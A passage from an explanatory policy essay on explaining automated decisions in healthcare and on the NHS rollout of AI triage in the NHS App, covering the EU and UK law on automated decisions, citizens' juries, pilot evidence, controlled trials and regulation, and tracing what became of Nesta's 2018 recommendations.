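Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had disputed this in their 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, part of its non-binding introductory text. The binding Article 22 lets people ask for human intervention, express their view and contest a decision. An earlier draft had included a right to an explanation, and its removal appeared to be deliberate. Wachter and colleagues accepted that people had a "right to be informed" about how a system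 worked in general, but not about why it had reached a particular decision about them.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the right exists even though no single provision has that name. They relied on Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The firm that produced the assessment gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good and, citing a trade secret, declined to tell her more. The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works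 and the result it reached.

The firm might meet this duty by telling her how different data about her would have changed the result. Handing over a formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. So in the EU, intellectual property would not automatically protect the algorithm that Daniel has to approve.

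But the right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It would not normally cover a second opinion that a doctor considers before choosing a treatment, or an alert that leads a nurse to phone a patient. It may also not cover advice to stay at home if the patient can still call the surgery. The case for a right is stronger when an app refuses someone an appointment.

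The ruling came after Brexit, so UK courts may take it into account but need not follow it. Parliament has since replaced Article 22 in UK law through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy. People must get information about significant automated decisions and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act's list of safeguards does not mention an explanation, but it adds a requirement to provide information, which could become something similar depending on how regulators and courts interpret it. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which was still under consultation,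 has a section on what that information must include.

The rules are stricter for health data, which belongs to the "special categories" of personal data, as the legal publisher Chambers notes. The old prohibition largely survives for these categories. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that software may make a significant decision alone using health data only if the patient has explicitly consented, or if a contract or the law provides a basis for it and there is also a substantial public interest. Consent must be freely given, so the NHS would struggle to rely on it if an app were the only way to get an appointment, and would probably need specific legal authority instead.

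Under the Act, a decision also counts as automated if no human has "meaningful involvement" in it, so Daniel's signature on decisions he cannot understand should not be enough to avoid the rules. But ministers can define what counts as meaningful, and could choose a weak definition. Loder and Nicholas were right that the GDPR could support a right to an explanation, but no court confirmed this for nearly seven years, and British patients still cannot be sure they have one.

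### What does the public want?

Most people dislike the idea of leaving decisions to machines. In a 2018 survey of 2,074 adults for the Royal Society of Arts, 64% were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. The Populus poll for Nesta that year also found considerable unease about health apps. But people answering such polls don't have to weigh what they might gain against what they would give up.

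The best evidence on that choice comes from two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes them. Each jury's 18 members spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. The organisers chose jurors who broadly matched the population of England and the spread of opinion in the 2018 survey, so 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with full automation at the start.

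The jurors considered three hypothetical systems in four settings. One was less accurate than human experts, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. Another matched the experts, and people could see which factors mattered but not how. The last was more accurate than the experts and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Setting | Less accurate, fully explained | Expert accuracy, partly explained | Most accurate, unexplained |
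|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health settings, jurors thought mainly about saving lives, wasting fewer kidneys and freeing up doctors' time. They noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors put more weight on explanations, which could help a rejected applicant improve or an offender change.

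This counts against the claim that everything else depends on accountability. It also contrasts with a survey of 170 physicians, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although those physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors may need explanations more because they have to answer for the decision.

The juries did not settle the matter for triage, however, because their health settings concerned people the NHS was already treating. Someone an app turns away is in some ways more like a rejected job applicant, who needs to know what went wrong and what to do next. The juries also heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker about the health settings, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be judged by them.

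In a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults for King's College London, 15% said they had used an AI chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. These people were evidently willing to act without a doctor's explanation. But choosing to use a chatbot is different from accepting one that controls access to care, and people may use a chatbot they don't entirely trust because it is available at any hour.

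### Explanations or tested accuracy?

The case for relying on accuracy is that patients already do this with doctors. Few people can follow a specialist's reasoning, but they accept it because training, results and professional regulation give them grounds for trust. If an unexplained system saves more lives, insisting on an explanation means that some people die for a principle they might not share.

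The weakness of this argument is the word "really". The organisers told the jurors how accurate each system was, but a health service has to find out for itself. The pneumonia records show how that could go wrong. Researchers usually test a model on patients kept out of its training data. Those patients came from the same records, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and usually survived. A model that rated them low-risk would therefore have looked more accurate. The error would have become obvious only once hospitals started using the model to send asthmatics home, which is why Caruana and colleagues wanted people to inspect models before using them on patients.

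That is the strongest argument for explainability, but it supports having experts inspect the whole model rather than giving patients a right to an explanation. The researchers caught the error because they could read all of the model's rules and knew enough medicine to see that one was absurd. An asthmatic patient told only that the software had rated her low-risk might have been relieved and not questioned it.

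Individual explanations can also create problems. The EU court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This is helpful for a refused loan, and most applicants can't easily change their income to get a different answer. But if a triage app told Omar which symptoms would have got him an appointment, it would be giving him the same list of phrases he learned from a friend. The explanation might remind an honest patient of a symptom he had left out, but it would also show a desperate one what to type next time. A quick way to reach a person who can overrule the app would probably help someone in Omar's position more than a better explanation of why it refused him.

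## How was the report received, and has the NHS done what it recommended?

*Confronting Dr Robot* attracted little visible attention outside Nesta, and there is little evidence that it changed NHS policy. Even so, the NHS has made some progress on each of the report's four recommendations. The most serious shortfall is in testing, because the NHS is rolling out AI triage nationally without having published a comparison with ordinary care.

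### Citation and influence

The clearest outside citation came within weeks, in a May 2018 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. It cited Nesta for the claims that AI could not replicate some of the complex judgements doctors make, such as those that depend on reading social cues, and that symptom checkers might be too cautious and increase demand for unnecessary tests and treatments. Nuffield introduced the second claim with "it has been found", but Nesta's own summary says only that a flood of demand could happen. The briefing used Nesta as a source on AI's weaknesses and did not mention its proposals for citizen panels and test sites.

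Nesta made most of the visible use of the report. When Babylon announced its exam results, Halima Khan, responding for Nesta, called them "a significant achievement" but argued that the best safeguard was to put patients and doctors in charge of AI's development soon. In the Health Service Journal, Khan repeated the report's case for triage apps and added a complaint that Babylon's GP at Hand discouraged patients with complex needs from joining, which had led to accusations of cherry-picking.

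Later that year Khan took the report to Oslo, where the prime ministers of the UK, the Nordic countries and the Baltic states were discussing health technology. In Nesta's *Good health tech needs citizens*, she warned that AI could become an unwelcome bureaucratic step before seeing a doctor. She also praised the NHS App, due to launch that December, as a simple way to reach health services. The NHS is now adding AI triage to the app.

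Speaking at a summit does not show that anyone acted on the speech, and similar language is also weak evidence of influence. The government's 10 Year Health Plan of 2025 promised that the app would be "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App*. Nesta had used the same metaphor, but so do many people who write about digital health. Indra Joshi is the best candidate for a direct route into the NHS, though her connection to both organisations is not evidence of influence. Nesta thanked her, and she went on to co-edit a 2019 report on AI for NHSX, the joint digital unit of the health department and the NHS.

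### Public and clinical scrutiny

Loder and Nicholas wanted a requirement that citizens and clinicians help design health AI from the start, through bodies such as public panels. They thought patients and professionals would see most clearly when a tool was making care worse. Asking them late would achieve little, because managers and developers would already have made the important decisions.

Under the National Health Service Act 2006, NHS England and local commissioners must involve the public in planning services, but they can do so by consulting people or simply giving them information. They don't have to set up a panel that can shape a product.

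The government heard from the public before it committed to AI triage. According to *Bringing together the 3 shifts*, members of the public and NHS staff at summits on the 10 Year Health Plan doubted that the NHS could sustain the investment and technology needed for triage through the app. They also worried about people who were offline, had low literacy or spoke little English. The plan still put the app at the centre of access to care. Ministers may have had good reasons for this. However, the participants were commenting on a vision, whereas Nesta had wanted people like them to work on the tool itself.

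Researchers have come closer to what Nesta proposed. A team at the University of Oxford is testing a triage system called Intelligent Navigation with a GP partnership in Sussex. A lay co-investigator, Rachel Gerrard, leads a panel with seven other patient and public members, who will help decide how to study the system and how to introduce it. But the panel belongs to one research project, and other developers have no obligation to set one up. In July 2026, after NHS England had announced the national rollout of its own tool, Tim Horton of the Health Foundation was still urging the NHS to engage with the people who would use it.

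### Controlled tests in real-world conditions

Loder and Nicholas expected a good deal of trial and error, because a triage tool has to give safe advice without overwhelming doctors, and they didn't think anyone could find the right balance by planning alone. They proposed that, before the technology spread, the NHS compare services with and without AI at designated test sites.

The obvious example is "My NHS GP", the AI triage tool in the NHS App. A patient describes a problem, and the tool asks follow-up questions based on the answers, sometimes requesting a photo. It then writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before the patient receives a call or text about what to do next, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026).

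NHS England's announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, is less clear about the clinician's part. It says the tool either directs patients to the right service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care. Read literally, this means a clinician might never see the case of a patient whom the tool sends to a pharmacy. An NHS blog post from 2026 does promise that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review". But if clinicians review only the patients whom the tool passes on to them, they will miss dangerous false negatives, which occur among the people it tells to look after themselves.

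NHS England tried the tool at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reported that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and that patient satisfaction held steady. In July 2026 it announced that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all app users by April 2028. HTN reported that those first patients would be in London. They may use the tool differently from patients in rural Sussex.

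Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reported that, at the time of the announcement, NHS England had not published how many patients had used the tool, whether demand had moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work. Without those figures, the 29% figure is weak evidence about demand. Suppose 100 people used to queue on the phone each morning. If 71 still do and another 45 now send a request through the app, the queue has shrunk by 29% but the practice has 116 requests to handle instead of 100.

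NHS England also didn't publish a comparison, which is particularly important here because patients were already moving online. Online requests to GP practices in England rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026). Phone queues might therefore have fallen at Wealden Ridge with an ordinary web form and no AI. The pilot sites were also unusual. Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said they were "a couple of GP practices" that were already buying AI triage, according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Such practices are probably keener on the technology than most, and better prepared for it.

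NHS England had stronger evidence for the AI notetaking tools it promoted in the same announcement. A study across nine London sites found that clinicians using them spent 23.5% more time interacting with patients, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026). It seems odd that the NHS has published so much less about the triage tool, since its failure may keep a sick person away from a clinician altogether, while a notetaking failure wastes a clinician's time or puts an error in the record that the clinician has a chance to correct.

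### Better tests, and when they finish

The NHS can run the kind of trial Nesta wanted. The University of Manchester designed one for Patchs, an online system patients use to contact their GP practice. According to ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), a public trial register entry, the researchers planned to recruit at least 40 practices that already used Patchs and randomly choose half to receive its AI add-on. The add-on flags urgent requests to staff and tells patients what to do next, such as going to an emergency department. The other practices would continue without it for a year.

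The main outcome is the proportion of urgent and emergency requests that staff complete late. Patients and practice staff chose this measure. The researchers also planned to examine accuracy, the use of NHS resources and effects on patients from different backgrounds, which covers much of what Nesta cared about.

The design has weaknesses. Practices in the control group could ask for the add-on, which would blur the comparison. Practice staff also decide which requests count as urgent, and the AI's flags might influence them, so "urgent" may mean slightly different things in the two groups. But the trial could still show whether AI triage gets urgent patients seen sooner than the same online system without AI, which the Sussex figure cannot. It was due to finish in April 2026, three months before NHS England announced its rollout. The register entry, last edited in November 2024, contains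 no results.

Oxford's Intelligent Navigation project runs from March 2026 to August 2027, also at Wealden Ridge, though its system may not be the one in NHS England's pilot. The system combines a symptom chat with a score for how complex the patient's health is, calculated from their medical records. Two people who report the same symptoms may need very different responses, and most triage systems cannot tell them apart because they rely on what each person says at the time. Using the score partly addresses Alastair Pickering's objection that software misses the circumstances behind a decision, although a medical record may not show that a frail patient lives alone.

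The University of Oxford says the project will study waiting times, continuity of care and value for money, but its description mentions no control group. If the results arrive on time, NHS England will have about eight months to use them before the national deadline.

The health department has also commissioned a rapid evaluation of AI triage, including its use in the NHS App, which should finish by the end of January 2027. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) describe plans to review research, interview patients and staff, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. The evaluation should help the NHS design the service, but it is not a controlled test. Shaw and colleagues say that evidence on AI triage at the first point of contact remains limited, and that much of it concerns expected rather than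 measured benefits. They also warn that digital systems often save time at one step but add work later.

### The objections and the NHS's reply

In June 2025 the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said in a statement that the NHS should rigorously evaluate any AI that helps with diagnosis before patients use it. RCGP's *NHS App has a lot of potential* repeated the demand and pointed out that many GPs were still struggling with slow basic IT. Telling someone to rest at home involves a judgement about what is wrong, even if the tool never names a disease, so the demand would still apply if NHS England argued that its tool only sorts patients and does not diagnose them.

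The BMA, the doctors' union, has also raised Nesta's worry about needless demand. In *Upgrading the NHS app may not deliver the patient care benefits*, it warned that direct booking by the "worried well" could overwhelm the service. It was objecting to wider changes to the app, and triage might reduce the problem by sending some of those people elsewhere.

Clow responded to the doubts by saying that the NHS could not keep tackling demand in ways it had already tried, because the "money isn't there". That is a good reason to try something new, but it doesn't justify skipping a comparison with existing care, since a tool that creates extra work would make the shortage worse. Phone triage, a simpler method, has created extra work before. In ESTEEM, a large randomised trial, patients whom a GP or nurse triaged by phone had more contact with their practice over the next four weeks than patients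 who received usual care.

The argument also depends on many patients seeking care in the wrong place. In its 2026 blog post, the NHS said 40% of people at GP surgeries and A&E could go elsewhere. That is about double Nesta's estimate of the share whose problems could be treated at home, though the two figures measure different things. Earlier estimates had weak evidence behind them. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, by the blogger amcunningham72, traces a widely quoted figure of 27% to just 56 GPs who classified their own appointments.

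NHS England has promised to keep the existing ways of contacting a practice for people who cannot or will not use the app. In Oxford's project, trained receptionists will also work through the system on a patient's behalf. This is probably better, because otherwise patients who phone get a different assessment from those who use the app. If practices move staff from the phones to online requests, people who are offline could wait longer, even though the phone line remains open.

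### Shaping the market

Loder and Nicholas feared that a few technology companies would control the data and sell products to a health service that did not understand them. They wanted the NHS to set rules early, decide who owned data and algorithms, require products to follow the five principles, and make room for smaller suppliers.

Practices can now choose from many suppliers of triage software. Rapid Health's Smart Triage already lets more than a million patients book appointments through the NHS App, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*, and Patchs, Klinik and Visiba are also available. But Nesta asked for "genuine choice", and buyers can choose well only if they can compare products. Shaw and colleagues report that it is hard to judge how robust these tools are beyond what their makers advertise, and suggest minimum standards.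 Patients have even less choice, because their practice usually decides for them. A single national tool could narrow the market again, and it remains unsettled whether the NHS should buy triage software nationally, regionally or practice by practice.

Regulation has moved more slowly than the products. In 2024 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with developers to learn how to assess new kinds of medical AI. This is very close to Nesta's idea of anticipatory regulation, in which regulators learn about a technology while it is still developing. In 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare.

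The commission's research, which HTN reported in July 2026, suggests that much is left to do. Of those who responded, 73% disagreed that current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were too weak, and 65% wanted more monitoring of products after they go on sale. These are opinions, and people who respond to such exercises may be more dissatisfied than most. The Patchs trial is a concrete example of the problem, though. The AI add-on it tested already had the UK mark that medical devices need, and practices were using it routinely, before researchers had finished testing whether it reduced delays.

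Responsibility for AI errors is also unresolved. Khan raised the issue in Oslo in 2018. In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal cases, warned that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over such errors, according to The Next Web. Healthcare organisations now generally carry the liability for clinical decisions. Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how these organisations would share that liability with developers and regulators if software began to triage patients by itself.

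Data ownership may be the hardest part of the recommendation. Nesta suggested that the NHS build its own high-quality datasets and give the public a stake in the proceeds. NHS England now plans a Single Patient Record, which would bring each person's medical history together and could make triage much better informed. It would also make access to NHS data more valuable to companies, and the NHS's £330 million data contract with the American company Palantir is already under review.

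### Decision-makers who understand AI

Loder and Nicholas wanted a new group of public leaders with the skills and authority to question AI products, and medical and management training that covered AI. They said the NHS had sometimes struggled to get value from technology, and that AI would be harder to use well than most technologies because it might require reorganising services across several institutions.

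Eric Topol's review of NHS training, published in February 2019, addressed much of this. It predicted that 90% of NHS jobs would require some digital skills within 20 years and called for education in AI, genomics and digital medicine. The NHS then set up Topol Digital Fellowships, which give health professionals time away from their usual work to lead digital projects. Nesta can claim little credit for the review, since Jeremy Hunt had announced it before *Confronting Dr Robot* came out.

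Fellowships can produce specialists, but a GP practice choosing a triage tool may not have one. In the Patchs trial, the developer provides the training and safety instructions for its own add-on. It makes sense for the developer to teach staff how to use the add-on, but it has little reason to teach them when to distrust it. The NHS is also giving more than 500,000 staff access to Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant. This will make AI familiar to many of them but won't necessarily prepare them to question a supplier's figures.

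Skilled local managers also need freedom to use their judgement. Ciarán Devane, chief executive of NHS Alliance, asked for local leaders to have discretion over the new technology money and for clarity about what would be mandatory. A manager who spots a weakness in a triage tool can do little about it if national policy already requires the practice to use it.
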